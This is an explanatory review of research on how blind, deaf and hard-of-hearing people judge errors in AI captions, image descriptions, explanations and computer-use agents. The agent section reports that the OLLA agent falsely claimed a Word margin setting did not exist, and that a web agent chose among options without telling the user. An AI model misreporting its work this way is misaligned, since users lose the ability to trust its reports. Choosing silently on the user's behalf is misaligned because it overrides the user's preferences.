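Afterwards, 68 of the 95 participants disagreed that the colour-coding had helped them understand the story, and 12 agreed. But when Shiver asked whether they would want colour-coding to show potential errors in automatic captions, 73 said yes.

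The comprehension scores don't show whether colour-coding works. Each type of caption went with a different story, and the colour-coded captions had more errors than the plain ones. Colour-coding might have made up for those extra errors, or the questions about that story might have been easier. People also scored 56% with no captions, perhaps because general knowledge was enough for some questions, such as one about the danger of eating mushrooms. The correct captions lacked punctuation and capital letters, and they came last, when people may have been tired.

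A team at the Rochester Institute of Technology then looked for a better way to mark doubtful words. *Making the Best of Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition for Captioning One-on-One Meetings* (Berke, Kafle and colleagues, 2017) describes a pilot in which 21 deaf and hard-of-hearing students watched a simulated business meeting with 12 caption styles. The pilot produced no significant results but helped the team plan a larger study.

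Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition*, showed four caption styles to 107 deaf and hard-of-hearing people. One was plain, and the others marked uncertain words with italics, underlining, or bold yellow text. The captions had an average word error rate of 23%. Participants liked the idea of marking uncertain words, but after trying it, 86% ranked the plain captions first. The most common complaint was distraction. Viewers had to watch the captions and their conversation partner's face at the same time, which they found harder when the text kept changing appearance.

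Participants also thought the marked captions were less accurate than the plain ones, although the error rates were the same. Their lower opinion may have been closer to the truth, since the captions had nearly one error for every four words and viewers of the plain ones could have been too trusting. But a lower opinion of all the captions resembles Ben's general suspicion more than Carla's ability to pick out the wrong readings. Shiver's comprehension questions and the Rochester team's preference ratings don't show which of these the marks produced.

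Newer studies add little. Samaradiyakara, Pathirage and colleagues (2025) designed caption glasses with eight students at a school for the deaf in Sri Lanka, described in *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience*. One student asked the researchers to "mark any errors, so I won't be confused". In a later test, 21 of 24 students preferred the finished system, but it also changed the amount and position of the text, so the preference may have had nothing to do with error marks.

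Pucci, in *Multi-modality For All*, tested colour-coded confidence in captions with 16 students watching a lecture in English, their second language. One of the four caption formats seemed to help comprehension most. But each student saw only one format, so each format had about four viewers, and the students weren't recruited for being deaf or hard of hearing.

### Marking important words instead

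Users have responded better to highlights that mark important words than to highlights that mark doubtful ones. In *Evaluating the Benefit of Highlighting Key Words in Captions*, Kafle, Yeung and Huenerfauth (2019) first showed prototypes to 12 deaf and hard-of-hearing people. One said they were sometimes "too lazy to read all the captions" and expected to pay more attention if something important stood out. The six who compared styles liked underlining best, with bold a close second, and the six who compared amounts preferred having 5% to 15% of the words underlined.

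In the main study, 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people watched nine short clips from online lectures, some with about 15% of the words underlined. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with four statements.

| Statement | Plain captions | Important words underlined |
|---|---|---|
| It was easy to follow the video and captions | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| The captions were easy to read | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| I could identify the important words and concepts | 3.1 | 4.2 |
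| I understood all of the content | 3.5 | 3.9 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Participants also reported less mental effort with the underlining, though they felt just as rushed. These are participants' impressions, and the study didn't test what they had understood.

At the high threshold, the experiment by Kuhn and colleagues underlined a similar share of words, and participants found it excessive. The tasks were very different, but the contrast suggests the number of marks isn't the only problem. The underlines on important words were reliable because three researchers had agreed on each word by hand, and they showed viewers which words to read if they couldn't read everything. An underline on a doubtful word gives viewers more to think about, and about half the time the word is correct.

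Automatic captions would lose some of this advantage, because software would have to choose the important words and might emphasise one that the recogniser had got wrong. A display could instead mark only words that are both important and doubtful. In the doctor's sentence, it would mark "fifty" but not "more". That would greatly reduce the number of marks, but none of these studies tested it.

### Why people ask for marks that don't help

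Shiver's two results are less contradictory than they look. The 73 people who wanted colour-coding were asked about marks that show potential errors, and may have imagined marks that appear on most of the errors and little else. The 68 who said it hadn't helped had just used marks based on real confidence scores. Similarly, some of Kuhn and colleagues' participants were optimistic about the highlights at first but lost interest once they had tried them.

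Even a perfect mark shows a deaf viewer only that "fifty" may be wrong, not that the doctor said "fifteen". A patient can ask the doctor, but someone watching a recorded lecture has to guess from context, and by then the next caption has appeared. Readers may also need marks least for obvious errors, because a nonsensical word stands out without an underline.

These difficulties are worst in live captions, where a few high-precision highlights would probably be more bearable than many less reliable ones. Parashar and colleagues' detector could be used this way, but at 70% precision it would miss at least half of the errors. With a saved transcript of a medical appointment, a reader could accept many false alarms to catch more errors, check only the doses and dates, and send the clinic a short list of questions.

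### Using the scores without showing them

All nine recognisers that Kuhn and colleagues tested supply word scores, so app developers who use them can choose whether to display the scores. Developers seem to have said little publicly about why captions usually don't show them. The Rochester results suggest two possible reasons: viewers find the marks distracting, and marked captions seem less accurate. The second matters commercially, because a company that marked doubtful words could look worse than a competitor that made the same mistakes without marking them.

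Software can also use confidence scores without showing them to users. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) describes a language model that uses them to correct transcripts of people whose speech is hard to recognise. On one collection of recordings, the corrected transcripts had a word error rate of 20.0% without the scores and 10.6% with them. On another, including the scores made the results slightly worse, raising the error rate from 4.7% to 4.9%.

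Preventing errors is better than marking them well, especially for readers who dislike marks. But a language model can make an error harder to notice by wrongly guessing a word that fits the sentence, as vision-language models sometimes do with printed text.

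## Comparing several answers to the same question

A confidence score usually comes from the system that produced the answer. A second system can sometimes catch a mistake that the first reported with high confidence, which is why some blind people already run a photo through two or three apps. Doing this by hand is slow, and the listener has to remember one description while hearing the next. Software could instead run the photo through several models at once and point out where their answers differ.

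Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built and tested a tool that does this. (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, is in this case the same thing as a vision-language model.)

### From nine descriptions to one

The user uploads a picture and types a question. The tool then takes these steps:

1. It sends the picture and question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three times each, and gets nine descriptions back.
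2. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits each description into single facts, such as "a person is wearing a red shirt".
3. The same model groups the facts that concern the same thing. "A red shirt" and "a crimson top" count as one claim, while "an orange shirt" is a rival claim in the same group.
4. It joins rival claims with "or", counts the answers behind each one, and writes a merged description that mentions "a red or orange shirt".
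5. It condenses this into a summary of what the models agree on, what they disagree on, and what only one of them mentions.

Asking a model the same question again can produce a different answer because models generate text partly at random. Users can also have the tool reword the question. When asked "Do they match?" about an outfit, Gemini answered that the clothes didn't really match. When the question was changed to "Do they go well with each other?", it described them as a fairly standard casual combination.

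People can read the nine original descriptions as a list, or use the merged description or the summary. The last two take less time to listen to, but they rely on a language model to match claims across descriptions, which it can do incorrectly. In the paper's example summary, a room's traditional style is listed both among the agreements and among the details found only in Claude's descriptions.

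### How far apart the answers are

Another of the paper's examples is a living room with a coffee table. The models disagreed about what the table top was made of.

| Material | GPT-4o | Gemini | Claude | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | – | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Glass | – | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Wood | – | 1 of 3 | – | 1 of 9 (11%) |

Entropy turns these shares into a single measure of disagreement. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of ways to detect false statements by language models, gives the usual method, which is to group answers that mean the same thing and apply this formula:

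$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

$p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If all nine answers agree, the entropy is 0. For the table top it is

$$H = -\left(\tfrac{5}{9}\ln\tfrac{5}{9} + \tfrac{3}{9}\ln\tfrac{3}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9}\ln\tfrac{1}{9}\right) \approx 0.94$$

The maximum for three materials is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10 nats, reached when each material gets three of the nine answers. The score here is close to that maximum, so these models are far from agreeing. *HalluScan* instead divides by the maximum for nine different answers, about 2.20, which gives the same table a score of 0.43. A user would need to know the scale to interpret the number.

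The 56% is easier to understand, but it is easy to misread as the chance that the table is marble, when it is only the share of answers that said marble. It also doesn't show whether the disagreement is within models or between them. GPT-4o and Claude each gave the same answer every time, so someone who checked Claude's answer by asking it again would have got "glass" all three times, whether or not the table was glass. The average entropy within each model is only 0.21, and the rest of the 0.94 comes from differences between the models. Asking each model once would always have revealed the disagreement between marble and glass, and the other six answers added only "wood".

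Other evidence suggests that asking several models is more useful than asking one model several times. In the DAISY Consortium's *AI Generated Image Description Myths Tested*, a small trial with textbook pictures, asking the same service again mostly changed the wording, while different services described different details. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) found that, on text tasks, two answers from each of five models were better for telling right answers from wrong ones than ten answers from one model. Using several models helped most when one model kept giving the same wrong answer, because the others often contradicted it.

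Percentages also don't show whether the other answers contradicted a detail or just left it out. In the living-room example, glass and the books on the shelf both get 33%. Six answers named a material other than glass, but none contradicted the books, which GPT-4o mentioned every time and the other models left out. Putting the percentages into words didn't solve this, since the paper's example calls the glass "poorly supported" and the books "moderately supported".

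### Fifteen people and nine hard pictures

Chen and colleagues tested the tool over Zoom with 15 blind and low-vision people aged 22 to 57. Nine were totally blind and six had some light perception. All already used AI image descriptions.

The researchers chose nine pictures they expected models to struggle with. Three involved tasks models do badly, such as working out which way to turn a washing machine dial. Three were poor photos, including one of a medicine bottle. The other three raised questions of opinion, such as whether an outfit matched. Six came from a collection of blind people's own photos and questions, and three from Reddit.

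Each participant judged three pictures with a single description, three with the list of nine, and three with the merged description and summary, for a total of 45 trials per version. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything that seemed wrong, speculative or a matter of opinion. They also rated how reliable the text was.

| | One description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
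|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per trial | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Rated reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |
| Factual flags that were justified | 18 of 23 (78%) | 69 of 86 (80%) | 91 of 104 (88%) |

The last row is calculated from the paper's counts. It excludes flags on opinions and a few irrelevant remarks, and counts a flag as justified if the researchers agreed that the claim was wrong or that nobody could verify it from the picture.

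With the merged description and summary, people flagged almost five times as many claims as with one description, and their flags were at least as accurate. If they had become suspicious of everything, the share of justified flags would probably have fallen. People flagged significantly more claims with both nine-description versions than with the single description, but the difference between those two versions wasn't significant.

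Participants also listened for different things when they had nine descriptions instead of one. With one description, 13 of their 24 flags were about missing detail and five were about hedging phrases such as "it appears to be", which are poor clues to whether a description is accurate. One participant thought the description of a graph about Taylor Swift's lyrics was very reliable because it sounded factual and didn't use words like "perhaps", but it was among those with the most errors. With nine descriptions, inconsistency prompted 97 of the 101 flags in the list and 112 of the 118 in the merged version.

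The fivefold increase probably overstates the benefit, because nine descriptions contain more mistakes than one. If a single description correctly calls a table marble, there is nothing to flag. If nine descriptions also mention glass and wood, a person who flags the disagreement is almost certainly right. The paper reports what people flagged but not the errors they missed, so its results can't be compared with the 49% of errors that Hong and Kacorri's participants caught when they checked groceries by hand.

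Noticing that models disagree also doesn't tell a user which one is right. One participant noticed that the models disagreed about whether the medicine bottle was square or round, and said he would know if he were holding it. He would then be less inclined to believe the model that got the shape wrong. Disagreement is particularly useful to blind people when it concerns a detail they can check by touch.

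### What people preferred to hear

Eleven of the 15 participants ranked the summary first, mainly because it was short and showed them where to look. Nine ranked the merged description second. It was more useful for graphs and other pictures where participants needed specifics, but some found it overwhelming.

The list was much less popular. "List is way too much because you have to remember all of them," one participant said. Its average rank was 3.07 out of 4, the same as for a single description. According to the abstract, 14 of 15 people preferred seeing variations to a single description, but that preference seems to depend on having software to organise the variations.

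People were more divided about how to show support for each claim. Five preferred model names and counts ("3 of 3 Claude"), four preferred percentages, two preferred words such as "well-supported", and four wanted no indicator. Those who liked the model names said they learned which models to believe. Several people found the words ambiguous, which is understandable given the example with the glass and the books.

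After the test, participants could try the tool on their own pictures. Fourteen of the 18 pictures they chose involved high stakes, including a medicine dosage, a dishwasher's control panel and the path of a tornado. Some participants valued disagreement itself when the question was a matter of taste. One man who often posts photos learned from only one of the models that a picture was out of focus, and thought he would have missed this with ChatGPT alone.

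### Would people also doubt good descriptions?

Participants' trust fell, and for these pictures it probably should have. But the researchers chose the pictures because they were hard, so the study can't show whether the tool would lower trust just as much for an easy picture, such as a clear cereal box, as for a hard one, such as a blurred medicine bottle.

Some of the drop seems to have come from the presentation. The list and the merged version used the same nine descriptions, but people rated the merged version 0.83 points lower. A "Disagreements" heading draws attention to differences that a listener might otherwise miss, and could do so even when the differences are trivial.

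Easy pictures may be much more common than the study's selection suggests. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that recent models very rarely describe objects that aren't there. If most descriptions are right, even a small increase in unnecessary doubt could lead users to reject many good answers.

Correct details can look suspicious when they appear in only one model's description. Some models' descriptions of a map showing how many Americans trace their ancestry to each European country included Romania and others didn't, so one participant flagged the correct figure. Another participant needed the labels on a graph's axes but wasn't sure whether to believe the only description that included them. In the DAISY Consortium's trial, Gemini was excellent at naming species while ChatGPT rarely named them, so a correct species name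 could easily appear in only one description.

Models may also disagree because the picture is unclear or the question has no single answer. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), an entry in a competition to find errors in AI answers about images, reports that its models tended to disagree where human judges did too. Such a disagreement is still worth hearing about, but it doesn't mean that one model has made a mistake.

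These problems make entropy less useful as an automatic warning. In a test of text answers in *BEACON* (2026), entropy over groups of matching answers had an AUROC of 0.595, not much better than chance (0.5). A detector that combined 31 signals reached 0.81.

### What agreement does to people

Comparing answers can also increase trust when they match. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study felt "pretty secure" about anything the summary listed as a point of agreement. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), people who saw ten responses from a language model took overlap among the responses as a sign of reliability.

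In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of agreement between AI assessments by having 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times, once from its photos, once from its specifications and once from both. Everyone saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the separate ones. The researchers selected cars so that the combined assessment was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate ones agreed.

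| Separate assessments | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, but hidden | 71% | 63% |
| Agreed, and shown | 80% | 75% |
| Disagreed, but hidden | 69% | 54% |
| Disagreed, and shown | 69% | 53% |

People accepted more advice of both kinds when they saw the assessments agree, but seeing them disagree changed almost nothing. These results may differ from Chen and colleagues' because of the task. Chen and colleagues' participants were looking for unreliable claims and had learned how the tool worked, whereas the car buyers had no explanation of what a disagreement meant. The buyers could also see the photos and specifications themselves.

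Agreement between models is often informative in real life, unlike in this experiment. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams of experienced trivia players gave their own answer and then saw answers from two AIs. The teams did well overall and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time, but this rose to more than 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer.

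The teams also trusted an AI that agreed with them. When one AI repeated a team's wrong guess, the team failed to adopt an available correct answer 64.5% of the time. A blind shopper who expects a can to contain chicken broth could make the same mistake if one model wrongly identifies it as broth and another correctly identifies it as tomatoes.

Players learned from experience. When the two AIs disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% later. But they could see which AIs had scored points, and people at home rarely get that feedback.

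### Models that make the same mistake

Comparing two models' answers won't reveal a mistake that both make. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions in text. Across 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models from different companies.

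Freedom Scientific's Picture Smart AI, a feature of the JAWS screen reader, can show image descriptions from both ChatGPT and Claude, and users told the company that having two helped them spot made-up details. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the two services' errors won't be fully independent, although the services come from different companies and Freedom Scientific calls them independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people.

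The closest evidence for assistive tools comes from *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), in which 17 vision-language models answered tens of thousands of questions about images. On the main test, the correlation in which questions the models got right was 0.53 between models from different families and 0.67 between models from the same family. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to only about three independent ones.

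As a rough calculation, suppose two models each read 900 of 1,000 labels correctly. The first column of numbers below assumes that their errors are independent and that each error is equally likely to be any of three wrong answers. The second uses Bugaud's correlation of 0.53 and Kim and colleagues' 60%.

| Result | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 858 |
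| Only the first model wrong | 90 | 42 |
| Only the second model wrong | 90 | 42 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 7 | 23 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 3 | 35 |

With correlated errors, the models would agree on 893 labels and be wrong on 35 of them. Someone who accepted only matching answers would be wrong about 4% of the time, instead of 10% with one model. But about a third of the first model's errors would still go undetected, compared with 3% if the errors were independent. These figures combine results from image and text questions, so the true numbers for labels could be quite different.

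Correlated errors do more damage to majority voting than to a display of disagreements. A vote fails whenever most of the models share a mistake, even if the best one is right. Bugaud found such failures on 1.5% to 6.5% of questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A tool that reported only the majority answer would have hidden the correct answers that the majority rejected, so Chen and colleagues' decision to keep every rival claim makes sense, even though the output takes longer to hear.

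The three models in their study are now well out of date. Their successors make fewer mistakes, but if Kim and colleagues' pattern holds, different models may share more of the mistakes that remain. The models would then disagree less often, and their frequent agreement would be less reassuring than it seems.

### Time, cost and privacy

Nine descriptions, a merged version and a summary take at least 11 requests to AI models instead of one. The tool can request the nine descriptions at the same time, but it can't merge them until the slowest arrives, and it writes the summary after that. Chen and colleagues chose nine partly to limit the cost and the amount of reading.

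Listening takes even longer. Nine descriptions of 100 words each would take four and a half minutes at 200 words a minute, which is more than participants had for each picture. Many screen reader users listen faster, but the time limit may still have put the list at a disadvantage. Comparing answers would be harder with live video or captions, because people would have to take in the alternatives while the scene or conversation continued.

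Picture Smart AI saves time by giving one short description by default, and the user can press an extra key to get longer ones from both services. This makes sense if people know when to ask for a second opinion, but they may not ask when a wrong answer sounds plausible. A tool could instead query a second model in the background and alert the user only when the answers conflict on something important, such as a dose or a date. That would save listening time but not the cost of the second request, and the lack of an alert could falsely reassure users, as with confidence warnings.

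Comparing models from different companies also means sending the picture to each company. In *New AI app for describing images and video*, a discussion on a website for blind users of Apple products, one person enjoyed comparing the models in an app called PiccyBot but was uncomfortable having pictures of family and friends described if the companies behind the models were storing or using the pictures. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study worked through all nine of the study's pictures but chose not to upload one of her own.

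## Explaining why the system gave its answer

If one model labels a can as chicken broth and another labels it as diced tomatoes, a blind shopper knows that at least one is wrong, but not why either model gave its answer. Explanation methods are meant to provide that reason, but most have to be adapted for someone who can't see the picture.

### What the usual methods would reveal

Suppose a recogniser labels a can of diced tomatoes "chicken broth", and the brand sells both. A heat-map method such as Grad-CAM works backwards from the score for "chicken broth" to find the regions of the picture that raised it most. The brightest region might be the brand's logo. To describe that region aloud, the software has to run recognition again on a picture it has already misread. If it calls the logo "a drawing of a chicken", the shopper hears a false reason that makes the wrong answer more convincing.

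SHAP and LIME give each part of the input a weight. Choudhury considers this feasible only for inputs with few parts, such as a table of figures, so with a photo the software must first group the pixels into a handful of regions. It then covers different combinations of regions and records how the score changes. Say the score for "chicken broth" is 10% with the logo and the large print both covered, 60% with only the logo showing, 30% with only the print showing, and 90% with both. SHAP averages what each region adds when it appears first and when it appears second:

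$$\text{logo} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(60-10)+(90-30)] = 55$$

$$\text{print} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(30-10)+(90-60)] = 25$$

The two weights add up to the full 80-point rise. The explanation "mostly the logo, partly the print" is quick to hear, and a shopper who knows that the brand also sells tomatoes could then ask the app to read the print. Someone new to the brand would have no reason to doubt the answer.

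Other methods explain an answer with examples, such as part of a known picture that resembles part of the new one. A blind person can't use the matching picture but might be able to use its name. In an app that people train on their own belongings, like MYCam, the closest example could be a can in the same kitchen. The user could then fetch that can and shake both to compare them.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different answer, such as "with the logo covered, the answer would have been diced tomatoes". Peixoto and colleagues point out that designers often present these explanations as pictures to compare, but a sentence works just as well. A counterfactual is most useful when the user can make the change themselves, for instance by turning the can and taking another photo.

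A tactile heat map could make a phone vibrate more strongly over the regions that mattered more to the answer. The map would also need to name what is in each region, because a strong buzz at the top left means little to a user who doesn't know what is there. ImageExplorer, a research system, breaks a picture into components that people can explore by touch. *Beyond Being Accurate* reports that using it made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors than reading captions did. Like Ben, though, they may have doubted correct answers too.

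Explanation methods for captions can break a word into phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, or plot the audio as a spectrogram, which Choudhury notes is difficult for laypeople to read. A deaf patient who sees "fifty milligrams" would probably learn more from the recogniser's second choice, "fifteen", because it suggests what to ask the doctor.

### Little testing with disabled people

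The explanation methods that researchers test most usually present their results as charts, which are awkward to convey in speech. Of the 79 user studies in Peixoto and colleagues' review, 33 covered SHAP and 30 covered LIME. Twenty-nine studies recruited domain experts, 33 laypeople and 17 both. Only one study included visually impaired participants. They reported how much the impairment affected their vision, and the study found no bias from it, but this reveals little about people who use a screen reader.

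Choudhury's search started with about 2,900 papers that mentioned accessibility or disability, 1,092 of which also mentioned AI, and ended with ten. Even among those ten, several study how users cope with errors and don't test explanations.

Peixoto and colleagues tested explanations on a very small scale. They built a prototype for Caroline, an imaginary blind traffic manager whose software predicts traffic from road sensors. Ten people with sight loss signed up to try it, four came, and one had to leave because of technical problems. The remaining three compared simplified and detailed versions of LIME and SHAP explanations, each with a chart and a written description.

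All three found that the detailed versions contained more information but the simplified ones gave a better overall understanding. One struggled with the detailed SHAP version even with its description. But ease of understanding can be misleading. The description of the simplified LIME chart explains that a higher bar means more influence, but doesn't give the height of any bar. The detailed description gives weights of 1,779 for occupancy (how full the road was) and 1,336 for speed.

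Caroline also has an advantage over the shopper because she can read the data behind the prediction. If an explanation emphasized traffic speed on a road she knew was closed, she could suspect that the sensor was faulty.

### Reasons or repairs

After an app called their cat a rattlesnake, one of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees wanted some hint of what in the picture had caused the mistake. Another, talking about AI's errors with race, was not interested in the reason: "I cared that it got it wrong. Fix it."

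These two wishes conflict less than they seem to. Both people already knew the output was wrong, so neither needed an explanation to judge it. The cat's owner was curious. The reason for a racial error matters mainly to the developers, who can change the model, and explaining the error to the person it offended doesn't repair anything. An explanation helps a user in the moment only if it changes what they do next, such as retaking a photo or calling someone.

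Some people would rather learn in advance where a tool tends to fail. In Alharbi and colleagues' later study of privacy tools, blind participants wanted to know where failures might occur and asked for training materials that blind people had helped to write.

### Teaching people how a system works

*Investigating the Intelligibility of a Computer Vision System for Blind Users* (Ahmed, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this kind of knowledge helps. The study used a Microsoft Research headset with four cameras. The headset played one sound when it detected a person and another when it detected a face, and announced the name of anyone it could identify.

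Thirteen registered blind people aged 17 to 33 wore the headset at a mock careers event and looked for a recruiter who sat silently in the far corner. All of them learned what the sounds meant. Seven also received more detailed instructions, including these facts:

- The headset could detect people up to 10 metres away but identified faces best within 4 metres.
- It needed to see a person's eyes, ears and nose to identify them.
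- It assumed that people stayed in the same place for 10 seconds after it last saw them, so it could announce someone who had already moved.
- It might detect a person but give no name if they were too far away or had turned away, or if the user's head was moving too quickly.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how they would teach someone else to use the headset. Each correct answer earned a point and each incorrect one lost a point.

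| | Basic instructions (6 people) | Detailed instructions (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find the recruiter | 1 min 13 s | 2 min 31 s |
| Workload (0 to 100, lower is better) | 23.5 | 23.1 |
| Score for what the sounds meant | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Score for how the system worked | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Score for what to do | −0.2 | 2.0 |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. The last is more interesting because the instructions didn't cover what to do, and people who knew how the headset worked had figured out how to use it.

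People with detailed instructions also behaved differently from those with only basic ones. Five of them looked from side to side, usually while standing still, which gives the cameras a wider view. Two people with basic instructions did the same. Six people explored mainly by walking around, which can make them miss announcements, and five of those six had basic instructions. One person with basic instructions thought the headset might identify someone from a foot or an arm.

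The lack of a difference in speed or workload is weak evidence that detail doesn't help. With 13 people, only a very large effect would have shown up. Three of the six people with basic instructions could see objects more than 6 metres away, compared with one of the seven others, which may be why the basic group was faster on average. The headset's accuracy in identifying the recruiter was also below 20% in both groups, by a rough measure available for only six participants, so good technique may have had little chance to help.

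Ahmed and colleagues didn't measure whether people doubted the right announcements. The 10-second rule could help them do so, because someone who knows it can distrust a name they hear just after footsteps have moved away and still trust other names. One participant with detailed instructions was confused when the headset announced the recruiter while a stranger was standing in front of him. His later advice to watch out for this shows the same kind of specific doubt as Carla's, which Ben lacks.

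### Reasoning steps that screen readers skip

Many chat-based tools can display reasoning a model writes before its answer. Perera and colleagues observed how this worked for 12 blind people, 11 of them totally blind, as they checked AI's work on spreadsheets. In sessions of about two hours, each person either analysed inflation figures for 162 countries or added formulas and formatting to a marksheet for 100 students. They used their own screen reader and the AI tool they preferred, most often ChatGPT.

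The reasoning steps helped 10 of the 12 people build confidence in the output. But the steps were often hard to reach because screen readers skipped the controls for opening them and read out the answer. Developers could fix this by putting a clearly labelled control before the answer. Easier access to the steps would help people judge the output only if the confidence they gain from them is deserved.

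The researchers observed 18 errors, 15 of them in visual tasks, and participants missed about half of the visual ones. Reasoning steps do little to help users catch these errors, because a model can describe a sensible plan for a chart and still produce one with its edge cut off.

Some participants asked for the code behind an answer. Code is easier to check than the system's reasoning. In a spreadsheet of marks, a screen reader user can also open a cell, read its formula and test it on a student whose mark they already know.

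Participants were more inclined to trust tools that were accessible and had a good reputation, and one admitted agreeing with the AI even when the data was wrong. Making a system's reasoning easier to access could therefore increase trust whether or not the reasoning is accurate.

### When a reason deserves belief

A stated reason is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. A model writes its reasons the same way it writes everything else, so a convincing reason may not be faithful.

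Yang and colleagues found that after a small model was trained to improve its confidence estimates, its confidence barely depended on its own description of the picture. But someone who heard a careful description followed by "95% sure" would naturally assume that the description supported that confidence. The finding was only about confidence, so the model's answers may still have depended on the description.

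Even a faithful reason can be a bad one. The recogniser really did rely on the logo, and the can still held tomatoes.

Explanations may also lead people to accept more wrong answers. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations increased users' trust or reliance. Two experiments from 2026 suggest the effect depends on whether people can check the extra information. Both experiments tested sighted people and neither showed them a model's reasoning, so this evidence is indirect.

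In Mishra and colleagues' study of used cars, seeing AI assessments agree made people accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle, people knew which piece the AI was supposed to place and could compare it with a precise description. They accepted fewer wrong moves and just as many right ones.

A blind shopper can't check an explanation like "the label shows a chicken". "If this is broth, the can should slosh when you shake it" would be much more useful. It doesn't explain how the model reached its answer, but it gives the shopper a way to find out if the answer is wrong.

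People may not prefer the explanations that protect them best. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which sighted crowdworkers made decisions on a visual task, and the designs that reduced overreliance most were also the least popular. Counting the errors people catch is therefore a better test of an explanation than the confidence of Perera and colleagues' participants or the preferences of Peixoto and colleagues' three testers.

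### Agents that act for the user

An AI agent can click and type in other programs on a person's behalf, so a misreading can lead to a wrong purchase or an email sent by mistake. The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps. If each of ten steps had an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 60% of the time.

Sakib and colleagues propose three safeguards for blind users. An agent should keep an accessible record of its goals, the tools it used and the points where it acted without checking. When a step fails, the agent should distinguish problems with the user's input from the model's errors. It should also ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. The proposals are based on six interviews, and the researchers didn't build or test them.

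In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used an agent called OLLA on their own computers for three weeks. They could follow its actions and review them with a screen reader. OLLA, running on GPT-5, fully completed 52.5% of 1,258 commands and partly completed another 34%. For each of those, it finished about two-thirds of the necessary steps on average. Newer models would probably do better, but a half-finished task is still a problem for someone who can't glance at the screen to see where it stopped.

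A record helps only if it exposes the system's failures. When OLLA tried to set custom margins in Word, it didn't find the setting and reported that there was no matching option. That report would seem sensible to a user who reviewed it, but its conclusion was false. Values read directly from Word, such as the margins before and after each action, would at least show what had changed.

Reviewing a record also takes time. Ten entries of 15 words each would take 45 seconds to hear at 200 words a minute, and checking them takes longer. In an earlier study by Kodandaram and colleagues, blind people who followed technical advice from AI described carrying out each instruction, listening to the screen reader, and often retracing their steps to make sure they hadn't broken anything. One tried a faulty fix for a screen reader setting two or three times before deciding the instructions were wrong.

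*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a web agent that showed a numbered history of its reasoning and actions. Four blind and low-vision people used it for a week and still had trouble tracking what it did. In 13% of the feasible tasks, the agent found several suitable options and picked one without asking. When one person wanted the cheapest sparkling water, the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavours or the better ratings. A history entry such as "Selected the first result" would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that there were other suitable options.

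The researchers then built Morae, an agent that pauses at such choices. At each step, it generates questions about what the user wants and tries to answer them from the request, the page and its previous actions. If something important remains unclear, it asks the user. Ten blind and low-vision people completed more tasks with Morae than with two other agents, including OpenAI's Operator, and Morae's results matched their preferences better.

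Morae is designed to pause when a user's preference is missing, so it may not pause when it makes an error. If it misread a price of $15 as $5, for example, it might not detect any ambiguity in the choice. A confirmation before payment could catch that mistake if it read out the product, total and delivery address from the checkout page, but not if it only asked "Place the order?" Users are well placed to check these details because they know what they asked for, although they would probably stop listening closely if the agent asked for confirmation too often.

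The agent in the week-long study also had a safety check for high-risk actions such as placing orders and deleting documents. The check was part of the model's instructions, so it worked only if the model followed them. A program that blocked the final button until the user pressed a key would be more reliable.

Another option is to guide users and let them carry out every action themselves. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Struggle to Success*, tested AskEase, an add-on for the NVDA screen reader that gives step-by-step instructions suited to the keyboard. Twelve screen reader users completed more unfamiliar tasks with it than with their usual tools, such as search engines and AI assistants, and reported less effort and frustration. Because users press the keys themselves, they can hear from the screen reader whether an instruction has opened the right menu before following the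 next one. They also keep control of the final step, but they have to do the work that an agent would have done.

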